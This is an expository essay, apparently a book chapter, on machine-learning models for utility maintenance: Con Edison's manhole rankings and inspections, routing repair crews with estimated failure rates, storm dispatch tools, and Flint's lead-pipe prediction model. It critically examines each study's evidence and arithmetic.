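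R = Σₖ ( Σᵢ e^(−[f(i) − f(k)]) )^p

Here f is a manhole's score, i indexes the manholes that had an event, and k indexes those that didn't. A larger p puts more weight on keeping manholes without events away from the top of the list.

The method's scores are not probabilities, so the list alone can't show how large the inspection budget should be. The choice of method mattered less than preparing the records. Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2012 that any reasonable algorithm would perform well if the data were well prepared, and that no algorithm could make up for bad data.

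The team first tried to predict events about 60 days ahead, as Con Edison's engineers had suggested. Its data didn't let it predict when within those 60 days an event would happen, so it lengthened the period to a year. To predict events in 2010, for example, the computer learns how much weight to give facts recorded before 2009 in predicting events in 2009, then applies those weights to everything recorded before 2010.

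### The Bronx blind test

For the blind test in the Bronx, the Columbia database contained records through 2007 and some from 2008. Con Edison withheld the 2009 events, received the ranked list, and checked where the 18 manholes with serious events ranked.

| Part of the list | Manholes | Serious events in 2009 | Expected from a random order | Manholes per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2,721 | 8 | 1.8 | 340 |
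| Next 10% | 2,721 | 2 | 1.8 | 1,361 |
| Remaining 80% | 21,770 | 8 | 14.4 | 2,721 |

Inspectors who visited a random tenth of the manholes would reach an average of 1.8 of the 18 that had events. If they had visited the top tenth of the list, they would have reached eight, or 44%, which is 4.4 times as many. This is unlikely to be luck, since a random order would put eight or more of the 18 in the top tenth only about once in 6,000 tries. The size of the advantage is much less certain, because with only 18 events the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 69%.

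The ranking's whole advantage came from its top tenth. The next tenth contained two events, about what chance would produce, so a planner with money to inspect the top fifth would have gained little more from the ranking. More than half of the events happened outside the top tenth, and even within it, about 339 of every 340 manholes had no serious event that year. If the planner had predicted an event at every manhole in the top tenth and none elsewhere, she would have been correct for about 90% of manholes, compared with 99.93% for the useless model.

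Random inspection is also an easy standard to beat, because Con Edison's engineers already suspected that trouble recurs in the same places. A harder test would compare the list with the manholes an engineer would have chosen without it, or with a ranking by number of past events.

### Report cards for manholes

Con Edison's engineers needed to see why a manhole was near the top of the list. Before 2009, a study of a single manhole took days and was still incomplete. The researchers then built a tool, which the engineers called the "report card", that collects everything in the database about a manhole on one page.

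One report card describes a manhole in Chinatown that appears on 14 tickets between 1996 and 2009, including one fire, five reports of smoke and eight partial outages. The manhole was the source of the trouble ten times. Its cables date from 1931 to 2004, and the installation year of one is missing. Workers inspected it five times and found something to repair on four of those visits. An engineer can see almost at once from this record why such a manhole ranks high. The card doesn't show the model's weights, so she can judge whether the rank is plausible without seeing exactly how the model calculated it.

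The tool was at least as useful for finding mistakes in the model. Radeva, Rudin and colleagues (2009), in *Report cards for manholes*, used it to remove outliers and misleading variables and to judge the model's quality. Outliers are especially risky in a ranked list because a manhole that the database wrongly links to several extra events will rise to the top. In the worst case, inspectors would start with the manholes whose records contain the most errors.

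The share of neutral cables in a manhole, which normally carry no current, was one misleading variable. Workers often replace cables and add more neutrals after a serious event. The database had only a recent snapshot of the cables, so a high share of neutrals suggested that an event had already happened, and the researchers could not use it to predict future events. As with asthma and pneumonia, the pattern in the data came from how people had responded to the danger. Wrong dates caused a similar problem elsewhere on the grid, where some models made perfect predictions because the consequences of a failure appeared to come before it.

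Rudin and colleagues describe their models as "non-black-box", but nobody could work out a manhole's rank by hand. The ranking model adds up weighted facts, as 2HELPS2B does, but it uses about 106 instead of six. Some of these facts are counts of tickets that another model has sorted using thousands of variables. The system is interpretable because an engineer can understand its inputs and trace them back to a record. If the sorting program mislabels a ticket as a non-event, she won't see the error in the manhole's score, but she can find the ticket on the report card and read it. This is much weaker interpretability than a doctor gets from a six-item score, but it may be enough for a planner, who usually has weeks to check a doubtful case.

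### What the inspector decides

Once an inspector is inside a manhole, the ranking has done its work. She looks for defects and grades each repair by its urgency.

| Level | Deadline for the repair |
|---|---|
| I | Before the worker leaves the manhole |
| II | Within one year |
| III | Within three years |
| IV | None; the job goes on a waiting list |

Level IV repairs are mostly large jobs, such as enlarging the manhole or rearranging its cables on racks. They are expensive, and riskier to postpone than the label suggests. Rudin and colleagues paired manholes that needed a level IV repair with similar ones that didn't. Among the manholes the model ranked as most vulnerable, those that needed the repair were more than one and a half times as vulnerable to a serious event after the inspection as those that didn't. An inspector recommended level IV work on a Chinatown manhole in March 2009.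 It smoked on two consecutive days that September, and the next inspector recommended level IV work again.

The comparison is good evidence that an inspector adds information the ranking lacks. The paired manholes had similar records and ranks, so the difference in later events reflects something the inspector saw underground. The comparison also suggests that the ranked list could be used to decide which manholes get level IV repairs first, and not only to choose inspections.

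Operators in Con Edison's control centers work under much more time pressure and use another ranking, of feeders, the high-voltage cables that bring power to each neighborhood. If one feeder fails, the others must carry its load and become more likely to fail. A computer re-ranks more than 1,000 feeders every four hours. By 2008, over 60% of failures occurred in the 15% of feeders ranked most at risk, compared with under 30% in 2005. The operators' software also identifies the feeder whose failure would do the most damage, which may not be the one most likely to fail. Operators must weigh likelihood against damage when they decide where to send help.

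### Did the inspections prevent fires?

A blind test shows that the list can predict events, but to prevent one, an inspector has to find the fault and someone has to repair it. Con Edison never ran a controlled trial of whether acting on the list prevents events. Rudin and colleagues say a trial was impossible because the grid needs continual maintenance. That is a good reason not to leave dangerous manholes alone for years, but the company couldn't inspect every manhole at once, so it could have randomly chosen which of two similarly ranked manholes to inspect first.

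The researchers instead used matched comparisons. They estimated from each manhole's records how likely it was to receive a given treatment, such as a repair, then compared treated and untreated manholes with about the same likelihood. They looked at Manhattan in 2008, when most manholes had their first inspection. Among the 5,000 manholes ranked most vulnerable, those that had a level I repair were about 25% less vulnerable to later events than similar manholes without one. This figure covers both minor and serious events, so it does not show that fires and explosions fell by a quarter.

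The 25% could be too low or too high, because matching only removes differences that appear in the records. A manhole gets a level I repair because an inspector found an urgent defect, which its matched partner may not have had. If so, the repaired manholes started out in worse condition and the true benefit is larger. But inspectors sometimes arrive just after a run of trouble, as they did in Chinatown in September 2009. Such bursts often die down on their own, so the 25% may include improvement that would have happened without the repair.

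Con Edison tended to inspect manholes with known problems first. Passonneau, Tomar and colleagues (2012) tried to account for this in a later analysis, *Multivariate assessment of a repair program*, by building a separate matching model for each year. They found that repairs did more good early in the five-year inspection cycle, as expected if repairs help most in the worst manholes. This supports visiting those manholes first, but it does not rule out the other explanation, that manholes with bad recent records also have the most room to improve by chance.

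One reason to take these comparisons seriously is that a similar one gave an unfavourable result for a Con Edison programme. The company used to test feeders by applying a high voltage, so that weak spots would fail during the test and not in service. Rudin and colleagues compared the tested feeders with others that Con Edison had rated equally unhealthy but left alone. The feeders tested with direct current did no better than the untested ones. Con Edison replaced that test with modified and alternating-current versions, and results improved until the tested feeders did better than the comparison group.

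As a rough estimate, if a level I repair prevents 25% of serious events, repairing every manhole in the top tenth of the Bronx list would have prevented about two of the 18 serious events in 2009. Repairing a random tenth would have prevented about 0.45. The ranking would have made the same amount of work over four times as effective, but about 16 of the events would still have happened. The benefit of a single round of inspections would probably be smaller, because many inspections find nothing urgent.

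### Inspection cycles and manhole covers

Since the ranked list has no probabilities, the researchers built a second model to help Con Edison decide how often to inspect. In this model, a manhole's risk jumps after an event, then fades toward its usual level, and an inspection lowers the risk for a time. The researchers simulated 20 years under different inspection schedules. Moving from a six-year cycle to a four-year cycle would prevent about 100 events a year, most of them probably minor, and would require about 4,000 more inspections, or about 40 for each event prevented. (The 2014 paper states the two cycles in the opposite order, but its graphs show more events with longer cycles.) The company can compare the cost of those inspections with the cost of an event. The researchers called these results preliminary.

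By 2013 Con Edison had inspected every manhole at least once, and it scheduled a visit to each at least every five years. So even a manhole near the bottom of the list gets inspected, which limits the harm from a bad ranking. The list can affect only the order of visits and which manholes get extra ones. It is unclear how much Con Edison's inspectors still rely on the list.

The research had a more visible effect on manhole covers. A vented cover lets gas escape, so a fault is more likely to produce smoke than an explosion. Rudin and colleagues calculated that a manhole's yearly chance of a serious event fell from 1.58% to 0.74% after it got a vented cover. A vented cover on a neighboring manhole reduced the chance by about 20%. The first result is impressive but needs some caution. A yearly risk of 1.58% is more than 20 times the rate in the Bronx test, so either these manholes were unusually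 dangerous or the researchers counted more kinds of event as serious. If Con Edison started by replacing covers where there had just been trouble, some of the fall would have happened anyway.

A vented cover also protects neighboring manholes, so the company doesn't need to replace every cover at once. If three manholes lie in a row, venting the middle one means that each is either vented or next to one that is. The researchers calculated the smallest set of covers that would protect each of Manhattan's 38 local networks this way, which spared Con Edison 15,865 immediate replacements. T&D World's *Con Edison Secures Safety of Underground System* reports that the company first considered replacing all of its old covers, but instead used the Columbia researchers' algorithm to target replacements. By the programme's eleventh year, it had replaced more than 120,000 covers and planned to replace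 another 55,000 over the following four years, which together would account for about 70% of its 246,000 manholes and service boxes.

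## How does a failure estimate become a repair crew's route?

Suppose a crew has to visit two manholes, A and B. The depot is two hours' drive from A and one hour from B, in opposite directions, so A and B are three hours apart. A model estimates that A will have 0.10 failures an hour until the crew arrives. If the crew goes to A first, A waits two hours and B waits five. If it goes to B first, B waits one hour and A waits four. For each order, the table shows the sum of failure rate times waiting time, as in the earlier example with sites X and Y.

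| B's failures per hour | Expected failures if A is first | Expected failures if B is first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The better order reverses when B's rate rises above 0.05, even though A has the higher rate in every row and a ranked list would always put A first.

Choosing the order is a version of the traveling repairman problem, in which the goal is to minimize the total time that sites spend waiting. In the better-known traveling salesman problem, the goal is to find the shortest trip. Here the round trip takes six hours in either order, so that goal gives no reason to prefer one. Tulabandhula and Rudin also account for each site's chance of failure, in one of two ways. In both, pᵢ is the chance that site i fails in one unit of time and Lᵢ is how long it waits.

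Cost 1 = Σ pᵢLᵢ

Cost 2 = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^Lᵢ]

Cost 1 is the expected number of failures before the visits, as in the table. It suits a company that makes temporary repairs, after which the same manhole can fail again. Cost 2 adds up each site's chance of failing at least once before the visit, and suits a company that immediately makes a permanent repair when a manhole fails. For a manhole with a failure rate of 0.10 per hour and a five-hour wait, Cost 1 is 0.50 and Cost 2 is 0.41.

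The choice between Cost 1 and Cost 2 can change the route. In the example, the order under Cost 2 flips when B's rate is about 0.043. At 0.045, the crew goes to A first under Cost 1 but to B first under Cost 2. To choose between them, someone at the company has to know what workers do after a failure. Cost 2 is awkward to minimize, so Tulabandhula and Rudin replace it with a simpler sum, −Σ Lᵢ log(1 − pᵢ). If failures are independent, minimizing this sum favors the route with the best chance that no site fails before its visit, which is a slightly different aim from minimizing Cost 2. At 0.045, the simpler sum puts A first, while Cost 2 puts B first.

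Even with exact probabilities, the best route is hard to find. If the first stop is fixed, a crew can visit seven stops in 720 different orders and 15 stops in about 87 billion. Software can rule out most of these orders without checking each one, but in tests with up to 15 stops, the computing time still grew exponentially.

### Fitting the model and the route together

Companies typically fit a model to past failures and then plan a route from its estimates. Tulabandhula and Rudin call this the sequential process. Their alternative, the simultaneous process, chooses the model and the route together by minimizing

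Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢf(xᵢ))) + C₂‖λ‖² + C₁ × (cost of the best route)

The first term is the logistic loss, the same measure of fit that RiskSLIM uses for clinical scores. f(xᵢ) is a weighted sum of the facts about manhole i, and yᵢ is +1 if it failed and −1 if it didn't. The second term penalizes large values of the weights, λ. The third term, the route cost, is new, and it covers only the few manholes the crew is about to visit, while the loss covers thousands of past records.

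The weight C₁ controls how much the route affects the model. When C₁ is zero, the method is the ordinary two-step process. A positive C₁ favors models that give the route a low estimated cost, which *Machine Learning with Operational Costs* calls an optimistic bias. A negative C₁ favors models that give it a high one, which the paper calls a pessimistic bias. If C₁ is too far from zero, the model no longer fits the past data well, and the planner should discard it.

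Past data often fit several models about equally well, which is the justification for letting the cost of a route influence an estimate of whether a cable will burn. Tulabandhula and Rudin illustrate this with six invented sites, one of which, site 6, resembles very few past records. The two-step process estimates its chance of failure at 0.50 and places it fourth on the route. The simultaneous process lowers the estimate to 0.29 and places it last. The data barely distinguish these two estimates. The estimated route cost falls by about 9%, from 4.7 to 4.25, while the loss rises by about 3%, from 15.7 to 16.2.

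A planner can vary C₁ to see the range of costs the data allow, and budget for that range. In a clinic staffing example from *Machine Learning with Operational Costs*, the clinic's estimated opening time varied by about 16% among models whose fit varied by only about 3.5%. If she already has good reason to expect a low or high cost, she can instead choose C₁ to match, which may improve the predictions when data are scarce.

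### The Bronx experiment

Tulabandhula and Rudin tried the method on 23,217 manholes in the Bronx, using Con Edison's records. They described each manhole with four numbers about its cables and past events, trained the model on failures in 2008 and tested it on those in 2009. They counted 211 failures in 2009, far more than the 18 in the earlier blind test, so the two studies evidently defined failure differently.

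They then picked seven relatively vulnerable manholes for a crew to repair and took the driving distances from Google Maps. As they raised C₁ from 0.05 to 0.5, Cost 1 fell from 27.5 units to 3.2. The AUC on the 2009 data stayed within 1%, and the training loss stayed within about 2% of the two-step model's.

| Method | Order of visits |
|---|---|
| Highest risk first | 1, 5, 4, 3, 2, 6, 7, back to 1 |
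| Predict, then route | 1, 5, 3, 4, 2, 6, 7, back to 1 |
| Fit together, with a larger C₁ | 1, 6, 7, 5, 3, 4, 2, back to 1 |

The two-step route differs from the risk order by a single swap. The route with a larger C₁ differs much more, because after the starting point it goes first to manholes 6 and 7, which had the lowest estimated risk of the remaining six under ordinary regression.

The more than eightfold fall in cost comes entirely from the model's lower probability estimates, which the method uses to calculate the cost instead of observed failures. The software finds the lowest-cost route for each model, so the route at C₁ = 0.5 would cost at least 27.5 units on the estimates that the model gave at C₁ = 0.05.

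The two manholes at the start of this section show how this can mislead. Suppose B's true rate is 0.06. A planner with the right estimate sends the crew to B first, at a cost of 0.46. A planner using an optimistic model that estimates B's rate at 0.03 sends the crew to A first. The estimated cost falls by about a quarter, to 0.35, but the true cost rises to 0.50.

The stable AUC is little reassurance, because dividing every probability by eight would leave it unchanged. The limit on training loss is more informative. By a rough calculation, dividing every manhole's probability by eight would have raised the loss by 20% or more, so the large cuts probably fell on the seven manholes and others like them. Seven records out of 23,217 can hardly affect the loss, so the data provide little evidence about whether those cuts were right.

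Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, also point out that this method calculates cost from predicted values, not true ones. They measure a prediction by the regret it causes, which is the true cost of the chosen decision minus the true cost of the best one. In the example, the optimistic model's regret is 0.50 − 0.46 = 0.04. Regret is hard to minimize directly because it stays at 0.04 for every estimate of B below 0.05 and drops to zero just above that, so they train their models on a smoother substitute. In simulated shortest-path problems, a linear model trained this way made better decisions than a random forest, a more flexible model trained in the usual way. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) uses the same definition of regret, based on the cost that actually occurs.

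Measuring regret for manholes would take a lot of data, because nobody observes a manhole's true failure rate, only whether it failed. At the 2009 failure rate, 100 routes with seven randomly chosen stops each would include only about six manholes that failed at any time that year.

Tulabandhula and Rudin ran repeated trials, with 100 random seven-stop problems at each of ten training-set sizes. The simultaneous process had a significantly higher median AUC at seven of the ten sizes and a lower median route cost at all ten. The AUC result is weaker than it looks because, for each problem, they tried four values of C₁ and reported the one that did best on held-out data, reasoning that this value represents correct prior knowledge. A planner, however, has to choose C₁ before she knows the outcome. If each value had an even and independent chance of beating the two-step model by luck, the best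 of four would win 15 times out of 16. The four models share most of their data, so the real advantage from luck is smaller. The cost result is close to automatic, since a method that penalizes estimated cost will tend to produce a lower estimated cost.

The experiment predicts failures over a year and assumes that the risk in an hour or a day is proportional, so the "units" of cost are not a count of fires. With 211 failures among 23,217 manholes, the average manhole has about a one in a million chance of failing in a given hour. If seven such manholes wait an average of four hours each, the chance that any of them fails before the crew arrives is about 1 in 34,000, or about 1 in 3,400 if they are ten times as vulnerable as average. The order of visits therefore hardly affects safety during a day of preventive repairs, and the company would probably gain more from a shorter drive. The order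 matters much more if the repairs will take months, or if a storm has already cut off the power and customers are waiting.

### What the planner and the crew decide

The planner still has a choice when several models predict about equally well but recommend different routes. She can look for the sites whose estimates differ most between the models, like site 6 in the invented example, and find out more about them. An inspector may remember the manhole, or someone may have repaired it last week. Outside information is especially useful here because the model has so little information.

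The manager also has to judge which cost is believable. Tulabandhula and Rudin argue that a manager is more likely to have a sensible belief about cost than about the weights in a regression. They are surely right when the cost is money, but in the Bronx experiment it is the number of failures before the crew arrives. A manager who knows her repair budget may have no idea what that number should be. She would need records of how often manholes fail while awaiting repair. She may also find one of the routes more convenient, which is a poor reason to believe the estimates behind it.

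The reported Bronx results cover only positive values of C₁, so they show the low end of the route's possible cost but not the high end. For safety work, the high, pessimistic end seems at least as important. *Machine Learning with Operational Costs* proves that, under certain conditions, the pessimistic version of the method is equivalent to robust optimization, which looks for the plan that does best in the worst plausible case. The proof does not generally cover choices among separate alternatives, such as the order of stops on a route.

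The planner can weigh both possible rates instead of assuming the best or the worst. Suppose she thinks B's rate is equally likely to be 0.03 or 0.06. Going to A first is 0.04 worse than the best choice if the rate is 0.06, and going to B first is 0.08 worse if it is 0.03. She should therefore send the crew to A first, and she can reach that answer by using the average rate, 0.045.

Finally, she can adjust the route by hand. Tulabandhula and Rudin suspect that people usually start from the risk order and change it to save driving. In the Bronx example, a person could easily have found the two-step route this way, because it took only one swap. Tulabandhula and Rudin did not test whether people find such routes, or whether changes made by hand improve a route.

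In this model, the crew's route is fixed before the truck leaves. Tulabandhula and Rudin leave step-by-step decisions to future work. A crew that learns something on the road would like to use it, but turning around adds driving time, so a small change in an estimate is a bad reason to redirect a truck. Suppose the crew has driven for an hour toward A when a customer reports flickering lights near B. The crew is now one hour from A and two hours from B. If it continues, A waits one more hour and B waits four. If it turns around, B waits two and A waits five. Turning around is better only if B's rate is now above 0.20, four times the level that would have changed the plan at the depot.

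### When nobody knows where the faults are

After a storm, the dispatcher knows which customers have no power but often doesn't know why. Power lines branch, so one fallen tree can cut off everyone further along the line. *The Information-Collecting Vehicle Routing Problem* (Al-Kanj, Powell and Bouzaiene-Ayari, 2023) reports that utilities depend largely on telephone calls, and that only a few percent of customers call. Many utilities send trucks to the first caller first, or use "escalation" rules that trace the calls back to a likely fault. Escalation works for a single fault but can fail when there are several.

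A lack of calls is also evidence that the power is on, though weak evidence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a street with 50 customers has lost power, and each customer has a 2% chance of reporting an outage. If the power is out, the chance that nobody calls is 0.98^50, or 36%. If nobody calls, the dispatcher should therefore lower her estimate from 30% to 13.5%, which is still too high to ignore.

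Al-Kanj and colleagues update such estimates as calls come in and as the truck passes each part of the network. Their method, which handles only one truck, simulates many possible futures before choosing the next stop, so it may send the truck down a street partly to find out whether there is a fault there. In a simulator built with data from New Jersey's largest utility, it did much better than the escalation rule. It also improved with better information, which the escalation rule failed to use well.

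*Repair Crew Routing for Infrastructure Network Restoration under Incomplete Information* describes a method that also chooses one crew's next stop after each visit. If a site has no power but the site just before it on the line does, the fault must be at that site. For sites further along, the crew has only a probability of a fault. Each move adds outage time equal to the travel and repair time multiplied by the number of sites without power. A computer simulates at least 100,000 outages in advance and stores an estimate of the outage time still to come from each situation. During a real outage, it would add the stored estimate to the outage time for each possible move and pick the stop with the lowest total.

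The researchers compared the method with two rules that a dispatcher could follow without a computer. Under one rule, the crew goes to the site that the most other sites depend on. Under the other, it goes to the nearest unvisited site. These are the average total outage times for one simulated network of 20 sites, where each repair takes 1.5 units of time.

| Chance of a fault at an unchecked site | Learned method | Most dependent sites first | Nearest site first |
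|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 230 | 252 | 746 |
| 50% | 406 | 531 | 949 |
| 75% | 563 | 886 | 1,131 |
| 90% | 671 | 1,132 | 1,233 |

When faults are unlikely, sending the crew to the site with the most dependents is only about 10% worse than the learned method, which took 16 hours to train for this case and up to 55 hours for the others. This rule avoids wasted trips because the crew repairs the line in roughly the order that power flows through it. When faults are common, the crew finds something to repair on most trips, and the rule loses time because it ignores distance. Going to the nearest site does badly in every case.

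This method gives every unchecked site the same chance of a fault, even though a utility may know that some lines are old or run under trees. The Bronx model estimates the risk at each site separately but can't update those estimates while a crew is on the road. A good dispatcher would want separate estimates for each site that can be updated along the route.

*Post-Earthquake Restoration of Electricity-Gas Distribution Systems with Damage Information Collection* (2026) routes gas and electricity crews together, and uses customers' reports and gas shortages at power plants to infer where the damage is. *Event-Driven Deep RL Dispatcher for Post-Storm Distribution System Restoration* (2026) trains a system to assign crews as reports arrive, and blocks any assignment that would break the grid's safety rules. It uses computer-generated storms and reports.

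### A dispatch tool at Eversource

The closest thing to field use comes from Eversource, a utility in the northeastern United States. *Operator-in-the-Loop Rolling Dispatch for Damage-Assessment Crews Under Partial Storm Information* (Shah, Tajmajer and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Eversource employees, describes a tool for the crews who find and assess damage before repairs begin. The tool reads the company's outage tickets and gives each crew a list of three stops. For each possible pairing of crew and ticket, it subtracts the driving distance from a priority score, then chooses the set of pairings with the highest total. The priority score uses fixed rules and no learned estimate of risk, ranking tickets first by whether the location is critical, then by the number of customers affected, then by the ticket's age.

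The dispatcher can accept, change or reject any assignment before the crew gets it. She can also lock a crew to a ticket, for instance if she knows it has the right access. Once she approves the plan, the tool fixes each crew's first stop but may revise the later ones as new tickets arrive. This is a sensible compromise because it avoids turning trucks around. Longer lists of stops were less useful, because five stops took two minutes to calculate instead of 45 seconds and were more likely to be out of date before the crew reached them.

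Shah and colleagues replayed a storm from 7 March 2025, with 27 crews and 272 tickets, and compared the tool with the dispatchers' actual decisions and with two simpler rules. Each method used only tickets that had already arrived. The last column adds up the customers affected by each crew's first three tickets.

| Method | Miles driven | Customers on the first three tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers' actual assignments | 1,930 | 446 |
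| Nearest ticket | 1,250 | 527 |
| Weighted toward tickets with more customers | 1,280 | 759 |
| Eversource's tool | 1,229 | 631 |

The tool cut the mileage by 36.3%, but sending crews to the nearest ticket cut it by 35.2%, so almost all of the saving comes from taking distance into account. The tool also gets crews to more customers early without extra driving. The rule weighted toward customers reached even more of them early, but crews drove an extra 51 miles. The replay does not include repairs, so these results do not show that the power would have come back sooner.

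The comparison is also unfair to the dispatchers, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. The real crews dealt with blocked access, safety holds and informal changes of route, while the simulated crews drove exactly where the tool sent them. Some of the extra miles may have come from good decisions, such as avoiding a dangerous road, but they look inefficient in a replay that counts only miles.

The replay also had no dispatcher to edit or reject the tool's assignments, so the mileage could be higher or lower with one in charge. The tool logs every edit, so after a few storms Eversource could check whether the edited plans worked out better than the originals would have.

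## What happened when cities followed or dropped a model's ranking of pipes?

In April 2014, Flint, Michigan, began taking its drinking water from the Flint River to save money. Officials failed to treat the water properly, so it corroded the city's pipes and lead got into the tap water. Much of that lead came from service lines, the pipes that connect each home to the water main. In 2016 Flint set out to replace every service line made of lead or galvanized steel, but nobody knew which homes had them.

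University researchers built a model that estimated the chance for each address. The city used it in 2016 and 2017, stopped in 2018, and resumed in 2019 as part of a legal settlement. Crews dug throughout, so their results with and without the ranking can be compared. Pipes are also easier to study than manholes in one respect, because inspecting a pipe can't change what it is made of, while inspecting a manhole may change whether it catches fire.

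### Bad records and misleading early digs

According to *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018), the city had to rely on more than 100,000 handwritten index cards, which officials found in the water department's basement, and a set of annotated maps. Some entries read "Copper/Lead" or "Copper/?", and many were blank. A service line has a public part under the street and a private part that runs into the house, and it was often unclear which part an entry described. The table compares the records with what crews and inspectors found, leaving out the few lines made of other materials.

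| City record | Homes checked | Copper throughout | Some lead or galvanized steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1,489 | 75% | 25% |
| Copper/lead | 1,076 | 10% | 88% |
| Galvanized or other | 2,094 | 5% | 93% |
| Lead | 84 | 29% | 68% |
| Unknown | 2,034 | 7% | 90% |

A blank entry was a stronger sign of danger than the word "lead". The researchers kept the records in the model because even records that are often wrong can improve an estimate. The percentages are probably too high for the city as a whole, since crews mostly dug where they expected to find lead.

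Officials chose the first homes by the lead readings in their water and by who lived there, giving priority to pregnant women and young children. Of the first 36 homes, 33 had a hazardous line. In the next phase, 165 of 171 excavations found lead in the public part of the line, although the records had suggested about 40% would. In November 2016 the researchers estimated that Flint needed to replace between 20,600 and 37,100 lines.

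The early estimate of how many Flint service lines needed replacing was far too high. According to WVPE's *End of the Line* (2026), crews dug at about 31,930 addresses, replaced 11,600 lines, and cut and capped another 1,380. Empty houses may explain some of the gap, because about a third of Flint's homes were unoccupied. The early digs were also concentrated in three neighborhoods where officials expected lead, so they were a poor guide to the rest of the city.

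The researchers therefore asked for a cheaper way to check a wider range of homes. The hydrovac, a truck that loosens soil with a jet of water and sucks it up, provided one. It leaves a small hole through which a worker can see both parts of the line. An inspection could cost as little as $250, while a full excavation cost $2,500 if the crew found copper and $5,000 if it replaced the line.

### How each dig changed the next choice

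The model feeds facts about each property, tests of its water and the old records into XGBoost, a black-box method that estimates the probability that the line is hazardous. The home's age, value and location were the most informative facts. A second model then adjusts the estimates by voting precinct. In precincts with few digs, it pulls the estimate toward the city average, so that two or three finds don't count for too much.

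Abernethy and colleagues' procedure repeats five steps:

1. Estimate the probability for every home whose pipe is still unknown.
2. Choose some homes for a hydrovac inspection, favoring those whose results would improve the model most.
3. Add the results and recalculate.
4. Send replacement crews to the homes with the highest probabilities.
5. Add what the crews find, and start again.

The most useful homes to inspect had probabilities of around 70%. Inspecting a home with a 99% probability would add little, because the result would almost always confirm the estimate.

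Sending a replacement crew without an inspection wastes an average of $2,500 × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the line is hazardous. That is more than the $250 cost of an inspection whenever p is below 90%. The true cutoff is a little lower, because a hydrovac can't dig through pavement and 20% to 25% of attempts failed.

The model's AUC averaged 0.94 on homes withheld from training. Abernethy and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 3% and a false-negative rate of 27%, but they seem to have swapped the two. The rates fit the model's overall accuracy of 91.6% only if it missed 3% of the hazardous lines and wrongly flagged 27% of the safe ones. That would be much better for a city trying to remove lead, because the model would miss fewer hazardous lines.

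The test was fairly easy because the researchers withheld homes at random, and many of those homes had neighbors in the training data. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) describes a stricter approach that withholds whole neighborhoods.

### The hit rate before, during and after 2018

The hit rate is the share of digs that find a hazardous line. The totals for 2016 and 2017 come from the City of Flint's *City Defendants' Response to Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2018). The 2018 figures run to mid-December and come from Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019). The 2019 figures cover part of the year and come from a local news report relayed by BlueConduit, a company that sells pipe predictions.

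| Period | Addresses dug | Lines replaced | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017, with the model | 8,877 | 6,256 | 70% |
| 2018, without it | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% |
| 2019, after the return to the model | 3,863 | 1,413 | 37% |
| 2019, addresses on the model's priority list | | | 64% |
| 2019, addresses not on the list | | | 3% |

The 70% hit rate was only partly due to the model. Officials let the researchers choose homes for hydrovac inspection, but Abernethy and colleagues write that their work had "less impact" on which homes got replacements, because those decisions were more political. The 70% also includes hydrovac inspections, some of them at randomly chosen homes. For replacement visits alone, the hit rate up to September 2017 was 81%. The researchers calculate that their full procedure would have raised it to 98%, but their simulation chose only among homes where the pipe was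 already known, and they stopped counting before the simulated city ran out of hazardous lines.

### Why the city stopped using the model

At the end of 2017 Flint handed the programme to the large engineering firm AECOM under a $5 million contract. According to Route Fifty, the firm was supposed to start in October, but the city didn't sign until 28 December, after the old team had left. Eric Schwartz, one of the model's designers, said in a court declaration that he emailed AECOM's project manager, Alan Wong, five times between January and May 2018 and got no reply. Wong said his company had only a "heat map" of the city, but Schwartz said his team had offered a probability for every address. Webb and colleagues say the firm had their predictions for each precinct.

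City officials also had goals other than the highest hit rate. Wong said the administration didn't want to explain to a council member "why there was no work in their district", so AECOM drew ten zones across the city and at first assigned 600 addresses in each. Mayor Karen Weaver later decided that crews should dig at every house in the areas they worked on. She recalled residents complaining, "You did my neighbor's house and you didn't do mine."

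In mid-2018 crews found lead in some lines that had seemed to be copper because the small hole dug by a hydrovac could miss the lead. Weaver gave up the hydrovac and ordered full excavations, which she said gave a "100 percent guarantee". The new aim was to dig at every active water account. Wong thought residents would not trust a computer model to tell them their pipes were safe, but some evidently would have, or at least trusted it more than the alternative. Arthur Woodson, a resident, told the city council, "They should've been using the model" (Water Online, 2019).

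### How much of the drop came from leaving the model?

Some of the fall from 70% to 15% would have happened anyway, because crews had already removed many of the hazardous lines. Subtracting the work of 2016 and 2017 from WVPE's final totals leaves about 23,050 addresses at the start of 2018. An estimated 5,300 to 6,700 of them had hazardous lines, depending on whether the count includes lines that crews cut and capped.

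| Way of choosing 10,531 addresses in 2018 | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| A perfect ranking | 51–64% |
| Random choice | 23–29% |
| What the city and AECOM did | 15% |

No ranking could have kept the hit rate at 70% over so many digs, because there were not enough hazardous lines left to find. The drop of 55 percentage points therefore overstates the effect of dropping the model. But the city would have had a hit rate above 15% if it had chosen addresses at random.

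The hit rate was low in 2018 because of where the crews dug. Webb and colleagues report that the five precincts with the most excavations that year had 1,565 in all. The model's predictions, made before 2018, implied that about 19% of those digs would find a hazardous line, but only about 8% did. In the five precincts that the model ranked highest, crews dug only 74 times and found a hazardous line nearly every time. The model overestimated the risk in the safer precincts, probably because its data still came largely from digs in dangerous ones, but it ranked the precincts in the right order.

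The 2019 results support this explanation. AECOM stayed on, and the hit rate was 64% at addresses on the model's list and 3% at other addresses. A change of contractor, weather or digging method can't easily explain a gap that large within one year.

It is harder to say how much of the loss came from dropping this particular model, because the city abandoned nearly all targeting in 2018, including the obvious step of starting with the oldest neighborhoods. Without any model, officials had found hazardous lines at 33 of the first 36 homes. An experienced planner with a map of house ages might have avoided most of the wasted digs in 2018, though she would have had more trouble after finishing the streets where hazardous lines were easy to predict. Webb and colleagues reasonably conclude that the case demonstrates the risk of ignoring data, but Flint never compared the model with a competent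 person working from the same data.

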